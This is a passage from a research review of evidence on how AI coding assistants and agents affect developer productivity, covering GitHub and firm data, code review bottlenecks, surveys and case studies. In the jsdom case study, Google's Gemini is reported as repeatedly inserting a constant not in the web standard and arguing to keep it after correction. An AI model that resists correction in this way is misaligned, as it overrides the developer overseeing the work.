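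The method assumes that without the agent the adopters' commits would also have risen from ten to 12. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two groups' commits followed similar trends before June. If the adopters' commits were already rising faster in April and May, that faster rise might have continued without the agent.

This check can't detect another change that begins in June, and developers often adopt a tool just as a busy period starts. Suppose the adopters installed the agent because they were starting a large project that would have raised their output to 15 commits a week anyway. The agent would then have added one commit a week instead of four, even though the two groups looked identical until June.

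*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Comparing engineers with themselves doesn't show whether AI caused the increase, because an engineer with a lot of code to write that week would probably use AI more, whether or not it helped.

Other errors make AI look less useful than it is. Some developers counted as non-adopters may use AI in ways the records don't show. When people adopt at different times, a simple calculation uses early adopters as the comparison for later ones. If the early adopters are still improving with the tool, the calculation subtracts part of the gain it should measure. Newer methods avoid this by comparing adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet.

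### More than 100,000 developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 developers who started using Copilot's autocomplete in 2022 or an agent in 2025. They dated each adoption from Microsoft's subscription and usage data or from traces on GitHub, such as a developer's first pull request from an agent. They paired each adopter with a developer who had made a similar number of commits in the previous 11 weeks and had not visibly adopted any of the tools.

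To allow for busy periods, the researchers required the partner to have opened a pull request one year before the adopter started using the tool. They used the previous year because many developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. Before adoption, the two groups' output moved almost in parallel.

The table shows how much output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, compared with the matched developers. Demirer and colleagues added the separate effects to get the totals in the last column.

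| Output per week | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% more | 741% more | 658% more | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 51% more | 187% more | 52% more | 3.9 times as many |
| Commits | 36% more | 109% more | 34% more | 2.8 times as many |
| Pull requests | 11% more | 65% more | 72% more | 2.5 times as many |
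| Projects worked on | 14% more | 26% more | 14% more | 1.5 times as many |
| Releases | 10% more | 20% more | Not estimated | 1.3 times as many |

The researchers round the cumulative gains in commits to 40% with autocomplete, 140% with synchronous agents added and 180% with all three. No group of developers went through all these stages. The autocomplete users of 2022 made about 18 commits a week before adoption, while the agent users of 2025 made about six. Adding the gains together assumes that one group's gains would also apply to the other.

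The percentages also give every developer equal weight, so a rise from one commit a week to two counts for ten times as much as a rise from 100 to 110. This matters because the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. With synchronous agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. The 62% figure is probably closer to the gain for someone who programs all day.

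To test how much of the gain could come from developers adopting tools at busy times, Demirer and colleagues ran the same calculation on two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra features, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Adopters of both tools became much more active at first. After 21 to 30 weeks, commits were still up by 14% with GitHub Pro, which could be chance, and by 23% with Docker. Docker may itself make people more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as the most that adopting at a busy time could add. That would still leave a gain of about 86% in commits from synchronous agents.

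The same test gives weaker evidence that agents increased releases. Docker adopters published 12% more releases, while users of synchronous agents published 20% more. The difference of 8 percentage points has a standard error of about 5, so agents may have added little or nothing to releases beyond what Docker did. But some people who adopted Docker in 2025 were probably using AI too, which would make the comparison understate the agents' effect.

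Commits rose by 199% after developers adopted Claude Code and by 43% after they adopted Copilot's synchronous agent, but the two tools may have attracted different people. Better models also seem to have helped. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues also cite research by Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, who found that weekly messages to Cursor's agent rose by 44% after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mostly for more complex tasks. Message counts don't measure output, but Demirer and colleagues cite two studies, including a separate one by Sarkar that did measure it, for productivity gains of 35% to 40%.

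### Why the gains shrink on the way to a release

The human work of reviewing and launching software limits output more when AI-made input can't easily replace human effort. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, the two only work in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels. Above one, enough of either can make up for any shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

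A simplified formula with this elasticity shows the consequence:

**Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

Y is output, X is the input that AI makes, such as code, and H is human effort, such as reviewing. The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. X, H and Y all start at 1.

If AI raises X to 1.5 while H stays at 1, output rises by 16%. Raising X to 2.8, the figure for commits in the table, lifts output by 24%. As X grows further, X⁻³ approaches zero and only the human half of the sum remains, so AI-made code alone can't raise Y above (½)^(−1/3) = 1.26, a 26% gain. With X at 2.8, doubling the human effort raises Y from 1.24 to 2.27.

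The full model applies a formula of this type five times, from lines to files, from files to commits and so on up to releases. It gives AI-made input a weight of 0.75 instead of ½. If output at one stage is G times its old level, output at the next is (0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) times its old level. Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines, where G is 3.28, the formula comes close to most of the measured gains:

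| Stage | Measured gain with autocomplete | Gain according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% under this formula. Synchronous agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they also help with later stages, such as drafting pull request descriptions. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the gains at the middle stages, and expect the limit to rise as AI takes over more stages.

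The estimate of 0.25 is fragile because it depends entirely on the autocomplete figures, and because a similar pattern appeared after developers adopted Docker, when lines rose by 183%, commits by 23% and releases by 12%. Part of the shrinkage may therefore come from how these counts behave whenever developers become more active, rather than from a shortage of human reviewers. The company trials of Copilot also found a different order, with commits rising less than pull requests, although those estimates were imprecise.

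Published software can also go unused. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google's Play Store recovered modestly from a long decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed little change.

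The new apps did not bring more use overall. Total downloads or ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell in the App Store, the Play Store and the Chrome store. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time for apps than before. Three months is also a short time for an unknown app to find users.

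### Finished work in 718 firms

Releases on GitHub are a rough measure of finished work, because many companies never publish releases there. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) instead uses records from inside companies. Jellyfish, which makes software that monitors engineering teams, supplied data on about 300 million events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, meetings, use of AI tools, and issues in trackers such as Jira.

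Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI at different times. Before buying such a tool, a firm usually needs security checks, legal approval and a pilot, and these take longer at some firms for reasons that may have little to do with their upcoming work. The busy-period problem is therefore probably smaller for firms than for individuals, although a firm that plans to expand might also hurry the purchase.

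After firms adopted autocomplete and chat assistants, commits rose by 9%. Pull requests rose by less and lines of code by more, but both of those increases could be due to chance. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished issues, which are counted only once the code is in use, did not rise significantly. Neither did the number of finished epics, which are whole projects or features in Jira. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%.

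Many companies would still be pleased with a 10% increase in finished work. The figures are averages for whole firms, including engineers who never used an agent, so the gain per user could be larger. But the averaging also affects the 30% increase in lines of code, so it can't explain why code grew faster than finished work.

The issues could have become bigger, so that the same number represented more work. To test this, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average prediction. Firms could also have done the same work with fewer people. They found no significant change in employment, but could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers. If the number of engineers fell by that much while output stayed level, output per engineer would be 16% higher.

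### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and asked for revisions to a larger share of changes. Review can therefore delay work both because there are more changes to read and because each one needs more attention.

The two effects multiply. Suppose a team opens 100 pull requests a month, each review takes an hour, and 20% of the pull requests need a second hour after revisions. Reviewing them takes 120 hours. With agents, the team opens 123 pull requests and 35% need a second hour, so reviewing them all takes 166 hours. If the reviewers still have only 120 hours, they can finish 89 pull requests a month, down from 100. A team can avoid this by spending more time on review, reading less carefully, or letting AI do some of the reviewing.

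Jellyfish, reporting on a preliminary version of the paper that covered 500 companies, wrote that code quality did not seem to be suffering. It suggested instead that the lack of extra features may be because engineers spend the time they save on testing or cleaning up old code, or because cautious companies use AI mainly for low-priority work. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the researchers revised the paper again on 14 November 2026, with data up to August from 655 firms and 720,542 engineers. Woodruff reads the new version as support for the view that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

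He and colleagues studied code review at a mid-sized software company in more detail. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company placed no limit on spending for AI tools. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

Output did double. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. But the estimated share of the gain that came from AI depends on the comparison:

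| Comparison | Gain in pull requests |
|---|---|
| April 2026 with early 2025, all active developers | 109% |
| Each developer before and after adopting AI, with one adjustment for the period after the goal | 42% |
| The same, but compared with colleagues in the same month | 22% |
| Only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, by two methods | 14% and 18% |
| Main estimate, which lets the gain grow with use and takes April 2026 levels | 46% |

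Neither figure in the fourth row is statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues think both are too low, because the methods attribute the company's steep rise in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. Their main estimate could be too high, because it relies on developers who had used AI more also producing more. People who write more code also accumulate more AI-written lines, so higher output may partly explain higher use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, which is consistent with AI use raising output and with output raising measured AI use.

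The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. In repositories created since 2022, developers who adopted AI opened 44% more pull requests, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older repositories. That fits METR's first trial, in which experienced maintainers of old projects worked more slowly when they used AI.

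Unlike in the GitHub study, AI users at this company did not gain significantly more than their colleagues after any of three new model releases. This is only weak evidence that better models don't matter, because the comparison group was very small by the last release, when only 36 developers still worked without AI.

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment.

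*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), from Faros AI, which sells analytics to software teams, reports similar results. It compares the periods of lowest and highest AI adoption at organisations with 22,000 developers in total. In the high-adoption periods, the median time in review was 441.5% longer, and teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review. There was no comparison group, so AI may not be the whole cause.

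### What happens to the code

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging. This suggests that lighter review did not let through many more obvious faults. But developers revert a change only when they notice a problem and consider it serious enough to undo, and less attentive reviewers notice fewer problems.

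Researchers can also measure the code itself. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) ran an analysis program monthly on open-source projects, before and after each project's first pull request from an agent. The program counts warnings about suspicious code and calculates a complexity score, which rises with branches and loops, especially nested ones. The researchers separated 401 projects with no visible earlier use of AI from 117 that had already used AI code editors such as Cursor, and matched both groups with similar projects that had no agents.

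| Average change after the first agent pull request | No earlier AI use visible | Earlier use of AI editors |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 36% more | 3% more |
| Lines added | 77% more | 6% fewer |
| Warnings | 18% more | 19% more |
| Complexity | 35% higher | 43% higher |

In the projects with earlier AI use, the changes in commits, lines and warnings could all be due to chance. Agents seem to have sped up a project mainly when they were its first AI tool, while complexity rose in both groups. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the rise in complexity as technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. An earlier study of Cursor by He and others, which they cite, also found a short-term gain in speed and more technical debt.

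There are reasons for caution about both results. In the projects with earlier AI use, complexity was already significantly higher than in the matched projects two months before the first agent pull request, so the agents can't have caused all of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues call such signs concerning but too isolated to show a sustained earlier trend. They detected earlier AI use from configuration files, which many users never create. They counted a project as an adopter only if it had at least ten agent pull requests, which leaves out projects that soon gave up on agents.

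The complexity score also doesn't measure how much longer the next change will take. In the maintenance experiment by Borg and colleagues, developers who inherited AI-assisted code were no slower than the others, though each made only one change to a small program.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that pull requests from five agents in popular projects contained signs of security problems no more often than human ones and needed no more follow-up work per line. The odds that a project would later revert a pull request varied widely by agent, from half the odds for human pull requests to 1.31 times those odds.

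Even if agents' code needs the same amount of follow-up work per line, each change may need more in total because agents may write longer changes. The median Claude Code pull request was about eight times the size of the other groups', so at the same rate per line it would need about eight times as much follow-up work. People may also have given the agents well-defined tasks, which would make the agents' code look better than it would on an ordinary mix of work.

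### Private code and late effects

Most commercial software is private, so the studies of public GitHub activity miss it. Demirer and colleagues used GitHub's internal data for November 2025 and found that public traces identified only 24.2% of the users of its asynchronous agent. The others used it only on private code. Among the identified users, 72.9% of agent use was public, so the public records describe those people fairly well. The records contain little about the other three quarters of users, who probably include many people working on their employers' products.

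Public records may also become less complete. Zed, which makes a code editor, disabled pull requests for a tool called Delta and has developers review and merge changes inside conversations with agents. By 16 September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes in this way, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*. A study that samples new pull requests would miss all of these changes. If the teams that rely most on agents are the first to work this way, such studies will increasingly describe teams that rely on agents less.

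The effects on finished software may also take longer to appear than the period the studies covered. In the GitHub data, commits jumped immediately after adoption, while releases rose gradually over 30 weeks. The company with the doubling goal took ten months to reach it. The records of the 718 firms ended in March 2026, when many firms had used agents for less than a year and had little time to reorganise reviewing. These findings are consistent with either a later rise in finished work or a slowdown as complex code accumulates.

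## Surveys and the gap between felt and measured speed

Activity records show how much code developers produce, but not whether they trust it or would give up the tools that generated it. Researchers can use surveys to find out, because only developers know how satisfied or frustrated they are. Surveys also reach developers who work only on private code and so don't appear in public records.

Surveys are much worse at measuring speed. To report how many hours an assistant saves, a developer has to estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand and subtract the time it took. A small error in the estimate becomes a large error in the saving. Suppose a week's tasks took 30 hours with an assistant and would have taken 32 by hand. A developer who overestimates the time by hand by an eighth, at 36 hours, reports a saving of six hours instead of two.

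### Adoption, trust and the wording of questions

*AI Coding Agents* reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by JetBrains, which makes code editors and sells AI tools for them. Between May and July 2026, 90% of respondents used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. Claude Code was the most widely used assistant, at 39%, up from 18% in January. Use of Copilot had fallen from 29% to 21% in a year.

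Other surveys give lower figures for agents. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 14% of respondents said they used AI agents daily in their work, "development or otherwise". By April 2026 the figure was 37%, or 40% among developers (Stack Overflow, 2026). Part of the gap between 40% and JetBrains' 68% may be growth over a few months, but the definition probably matters too. The 2025 Stack Overflow question described agents as "autonomous software entities that can operate with minimal to no direct human intervention", so somebody who follows Claude Code step by step could reasonably have answered no. JetBrains counted any use of an agent, local or remote.

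The samples differ as well. JetBrains set quotas by region and weighted the answers by factors that included familiarity with its products. Stack Overflow's annual survey takes whoever responds to notices on its website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains. Until 2025 Stack Overflow asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2026 it asked, "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?" A programmer who uses a chatbot only for work emails should answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

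High adoption doesn't prove that the tools help, since employers may expect their staff to use them. The *Survey Questions* from DORA, Google's research programme on how software teams work, include one on how far people feel that using AI at work is mandatory. Google Cloud (2025) reported that 90% of respondents to DORA's 2025 survey used AI at work and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive.

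Trust is a good subject for a survey, but the results depend heavily on the answers on offer. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" used for development. About 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it. A year later the question was about trust in "the output from AI tools or AI agents" at work, with a new set of answers:

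| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) adds up the four trusting answers to get 87% and calls this a huge increase on the year before. But a developer who doubts AI code in general and tests all of it would have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and the first answer in 2026 without changing their mind. DORA uses another scale. In Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), 24% trusted AI "a great deal" or "a lot" and 30% "a little" or "not at all", none of which expresses active distrust.

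The reported result of a survey can also differ from what respondents were asked. Stack Overflow reported in 2025 that 52% of developers agreed that AI had had a positive effect on their productivity, but the question was whether AI had "changed how you complete development work". A developer whom AI had slowed down could truthfully answer yes. Stack Overflow separately asked users of agents about productivity, and 69% agreed that agents had increased theirs.

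The frustrations listed in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey are easier to interpret. Two thirds of respondents reported "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI code takes more time. These answers show which problems are common, but not how often each developer runs into them.

### Feeling productive and accepting suggestions

Companies would like to replace questionnaires with data their tools record automatically. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) compared the two for users of GitHub Copilot's free preview. In early 2022 GitHub emailed a questionnaire to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 of the replies to four weeks of usage records. The questionnaire asked how far people agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot" and "I feel more fulfilled with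 my job when using GitHub Copilot." The study averaged each person's answers into one score and compared it with dozens of usage measures.

The acceptance rate, meaning the share of displayed suggestions that a developer accepted, had the strongest correlation with the score. That correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in how productive people felt. Measures of whether the code lasted had weaker correlations, and the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had almost none.

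Ziegler and colleagues think this makes sense because a rough suggestion that a developer reworks can be more useful than a correct but obvious line. The result also fits a less flattering explanation, that developers feel productive when they accept code, whether or not they keep it.

The correlation between acceptance rates and perceived productivity doesn't show that either reflects real productivity, because the study compared neither with the time a task took or the work finished. Developers who like Copilot may accept more suggestions and rate it more highly without working any faster. In RealHumanEval, acceptance rates were a poor guide to which model made people faster.

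Ziegler and colleagues, who all worked at GitHub, acknowledge much of this. They point out that cutting every suggestion in half would raise the acceptance rate with little or no benefit, and that a faulty tab key could accept 80% of suggestions by accident.

### Satisfaction and time saved at a bank

In the BNY survey, most developers were satisfied with Copilot, although most also reported saving less than an hour a week. The survey asked "On average, how much time is saved with GitHub Copilot per week?" and offered five answers from "no time savings" to "2+ hours per week". Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between developers' answers to this question and their satisfaction. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied while reporting savings of only about half an hour, and more than 100 reported saving at least two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

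The top answer groups someone who saves two hours with someone who saves 15, so the survey can't give an average. Other companies ask about much larger savings. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers telling the software company Atlassian that AI saves them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The assistants improved over that year, so they probably didn't start saving far less time. The drop could be due to different respondents, a different question, or developers becoming so used to AI that they have forgotten how long things used to take.

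To find out what the two questions left out, Chen and colleagues interviewed 11 people at the bank, three of them managers. They grouped the answers into six factors:

- **Self-sufficiency:** whether developers can get help without interrupting colleagues. One who had to upgrade 30 to 40 libraries no longer visited Stack Overflow.
- **Frustration and mental load:** one developer had to ask the same question four or five times to get a correct answer.
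- **Rate and quality of finished tasks:** one estimated that generating tests had gone from a day's work to an hour's.
- **Ease of peer review:** some reviewers spent extra time repairing juniors' code, while senior developers used Copilot to summarise changes.
- **Technical expertise:** a manager worried that new staff accept code because it works and never learn the technology behind it.
- **Ownership of the work:** people who wrote most of a program themselves know where to look when it fails.

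Chen and colleagues note that established frameworks such as SPACE leave out expertise and ownership. Both change over months or years, so a weekly estimate of time saved would miss them. Eleven interviews can show that a factor matters to some people, but not how many it affects or how much.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. To measure speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked about the value of their work in three ways. First, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Second, it asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Third, it asked what fraction of the value of their work they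 would have produced without AI.

The median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and the median answer on speed was 3 times. METR had expected the speed answer to be higher, but the value answers were also inconsistent with each other. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to produce the value they produced in one month with it should also say that they would have produced half as much in one month without it, but many respondents did not.

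The answers were still moderately consistent, and METR removed only 10 of 359 people for contradictory or impossible replies. But consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because a person can hold the same mistaken belief in every answer. Respondents thought that in March 2025 AI had made their work about 1.3 times as valuable. Developers in METR's first trial, held around that time, similarly believed that AI had made them faster, when it had slowed them down.

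METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They know the result of that trial, so they may have corrected their answers towards the truth, or overcorrected. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR weakly favours the first explanation.

METR then looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Only two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't match what it knew of agents' abilities. A fifth seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount, but METR thought the gain was in quantity rather than value. The last two gave too little detail to judge. This check covered only the most extreme answers, so it doesn't show how far off the typical answer is.

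The sample also favours enthusiasts. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and others came through its staff's networks. In another question, the median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of AI's value, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries and some respondents offered more than their whole pay.

### Why developers might misjudge their speed

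METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that both asked developers how much time AI saved and measured it for the same people. The developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, they would have estimated about 80 minutes with AI and needed about 119, a difference of about 39 minutes.

One explanation is that developers don't count the time they spend waiting for the assistant. In the screen recordings, waiting took about 4% of the time when AI was allowed, or roughly 5 of the 119 minutes. Even if developers also forgot all of the roughly 11 minutes they spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output, more than half of the gap between felt and measured speed would remain.

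The developers' own time reports showed almost the same slowdown as the videos. They seem to have known how long the work took but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. A developer who thought 119 minutes was a 20% saving would have to believe that the task would have taken about 149 minutes by hand.

Uncounted waiting may matter more with agents that run for 20 minutes at a time. Waiting should be counted if the developer watches the screen, but not if they do other useful work. METR (2026) argues that calculating a speed-up requires detailed data on prompting, waiting and checking, such as tool logs or recordings, which a questionnaire can't supply.

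Work that takes less effort may also feel shorter. Some developers in METR's trial found AI less tiring. In GitHub's questionnaire, answers about speed, effort and job satisfaction rose and fell together, which could mean that people were reporting one general impression or that the tool really saved both time and effort. The BNY survey is some evidence against the idea that easier work feels shorter, because hundreds of developers there were very happy with Copilot and still reported saving little time. None of these studies recorded effort, felt time and actual time for the same tasks, which a proper test would need.

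Developers might also remember the time an agent fixed a bug in one attempt and forget the failures. None of the studies described here tests this directly, and the indirect evidence counts against it. Developers remember failures well enough that two thirds of them report nearly correct code as a frustration. In METR's trial, outside experts, who had no successes of their own to remember, predicted even larger time savings than the developers did, and the developers' own estimate hardly changed over the course of the trial.

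A simpler possibility is that people report what they expected. That would explain why the estimate barely changed, why outsiders made the same mistake and perhaps why METR's staff gave the lowest answers in the survey. Expectations are hard to correct because a developer never sees the same task done both with and without AI. The participants who overrated the security of their code similarly got no feedback showing that it was insecure.

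### Faster at tasks that matter less

Some large claims about speed may be true and still exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a dashboard would take a developer 10 hours to build by hand but takes 2 with an agent. The developer is 5 times as fast on that task. But if the dashboard is worth only as much to the team as 3 hours of ordinary work, the gain is one hour.

Over a week, the two measures give different results. If a developer spends 8 of 40 hours on four such dashboards and the other 32 on ordinary work that AI doesn't affect, the week's work would have taken 72 hours by hand, or 1.8 times as long. At 3 hours of value per dashboard, it is worth 32 + 4 × 3 = 44 hours, or 1.1 times the hours worked.

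AI makes some tasks quicker to do, so people do more of them, which METR calls task substitution. Under certain assumptions, the true gain in value lies between the speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI and the speed-up on the tasks they do now.

In one of METR's examples, an engineer writes documents and pull requests in an eight-hour day. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer gets the most value by spending half the day on each.

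| | Documents per day | Pull requests per day | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 | 0.8 | √3.2 = 1.79 |
| With AI | 4 | 4 | √16 = 4 |

The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, making the engineer 1.67 times as fast. The new day's work would take 4 + 4 × 5 = 24 hours without AI instead of 8, making the engineer 3 times as fast. The engineer can correctly report the threefold speedup even though value rises by a factor of only 4 / 1.79 = 2.24.

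Estimates based on the old tasks are too low because they ignore the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. Estimates based on the new tasks are too high because developers without AI would have chosen a different mix. For example, an engineer who had to write pull requests by hand would produce the same value by writing fewer of them and more documents.

The extreme case is what METR calls a "Cadillac task", something people do only because AI has made it easy. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Work that would have taken months took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests they were worth little to him compared with the effort. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks may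 partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

If developers left a task undone before AI, that shows only that it wasn't worth the time it would have taken. A dashboard that would have taken 10 hours to build might be worth 9 hours of a developer's time, so building it in 2 hours with AI would gain 7. If it is worth only one hour, the developer loses an hour while feeling five times as fast. Survey questions about speed alone can't distinguish these cases, which is why METR also asked about value.

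Substitution would explain why METR's respondents gave a higher figure for speed than for value. It could also partly explain why the 718 firms wrote more code without finishing significantly more issues, if some of the extra code was for work nobody had listed as an issue. It can't explain the misjudgement in METR's first trial, because those developers listed their tasks before knowing which ones they could use AI for.

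METR's ordering of the three gains also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. A developer who wrongly believes an agent is fast at some kind of task may do more of it and deliver less than before.

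## Case studies of single developers, teams and projects

A case study examines one developer, team or project more closely than a survey can, and combines several sources of evidence, such as time records, the finished code and interviews. Under software engineering guidelines for such studies, researchers should describe the case and its context, their research questions, and how they collected and analysed the data. Few of the best-known accounts of AI-assisted programming do all this, and several are blog posts by people who took part.

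A good case study can show that something is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. Its weak point is usually the comparison, because the figure for how long the work would have taken without AI comes from a plan, a memory or a guess.

### One maintainer in METR's trial

Domenic Denicola, one of the 16 developers in METR's first trial, is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a JavaScript program of about a million lines that imitates most of a web browser. Denicola worked on 19 issues over weekends in March and April 2025. A coin flip for each issue determined whether Denicola could use AI, which was allowed on nine and forbidden on ten.

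This case does compare work with and without AI, but 19 issues are too few to show an effect. One speed problem took 4 hours 7 minutes with AI against a forecast of 30 minutes, while a bug fix without AI took 6 minutes against a forecast of 20. Denicola considered whether METR had been unlucky, and concluded that the average over all 246 issues is a better guide than any one developer's results.

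The reports Denicola wrote after each issue are the more useful part of this case. The agent kept failing to follow the project's conventions for tests, although the neighbouring folders were full of examples. After Denicola reworded the prompt many times, it produced three or four acceptable tests in a row and then went wrong again. On another issue, Google's Gemini kept adding a constant that isn't in the official web standard, and responded to correction with arguments for keeping it. Denicola found repetitive work more engaging with an agent, but not faster.

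Denicola hadn't written any instruction files for the agent, judging that nine issues were too few to justify the effort. That supports the objection that the trial gave developers little reason to prepare their projects for AI. But Denicola doubts that inexperience with agents explains much of the slowdown. METR paid the same hourly rate with and without AI, so Denicola had little to gain from either result.

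### A team of one at a bank

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) is a case study of an engineer at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco who took on a project planned for a team of four. In August and September 2025, the engineer built a digital signature service that had to work with the bank's existing systems. One agent drew up requirements, another wrote detailed specifications, and two wrote code. The engineer checked all code containing business rules and let an agent work alone on routine parts.

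One engineer finished the project in nine weeks, while the plan was for four engineers to take 18. That is 88% less work in half the time, but the 18 weeks were only a plan. The paper also reports that the team used to deliver four or five features in 12 weeks. At that rate, this project's five features would have taken 12 to 15 weeks, so the project saved 25% to 40% of the calendar time and still over 80% of the engineers' time.

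Another of the paper's comparisons is inconsistent. It reports that effort fell from 8.93 hours per "complexity point" to 2.2 and calls this a 51% reduction, though it is 75%. At 2.2 hours each, the project's 890 points would take one person about 218 hours a week for nine weeks, but a week has only 168 hours. Elsewhere the paper reports 2.20 points per hour, which works out to a plausible 45 hours a week, so the researchers may have confused the two units. They write that the figures address different questions.

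The bank also made two changes at once, introducing agents and removing three people. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the saving to fewer handovers, since questions that used to need a meeting took minutes. An engineer working alone without AI would avoid some of those meetings too. The engineer had eight years' experience, four of them at the bank, and the researchers think the arrangement depended on that knowledge. Undocumented behaviour in the older systems was the most frequent cause of incomplete specifications, which led to rework.

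One of the researchers was the engineer, and three of the five work at the bank. All 113 integration tests passed, but agents had drafted them, and the bank's system blocks any feature that fails one. A specialist's accessibility review was a more independent check. The project had one known defect before release, an accessibility bug, and none afterwards. The researchers don't recommend a team of one, because the project stalls if that person leaves. They suggest two engineers and a part-time product strategist, but they haven't tried that arrangement.

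### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes its rewrite from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. The old version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The rewrite took one engineer 11 days in May 2026, and the model use cost about $165,000 at list prices.

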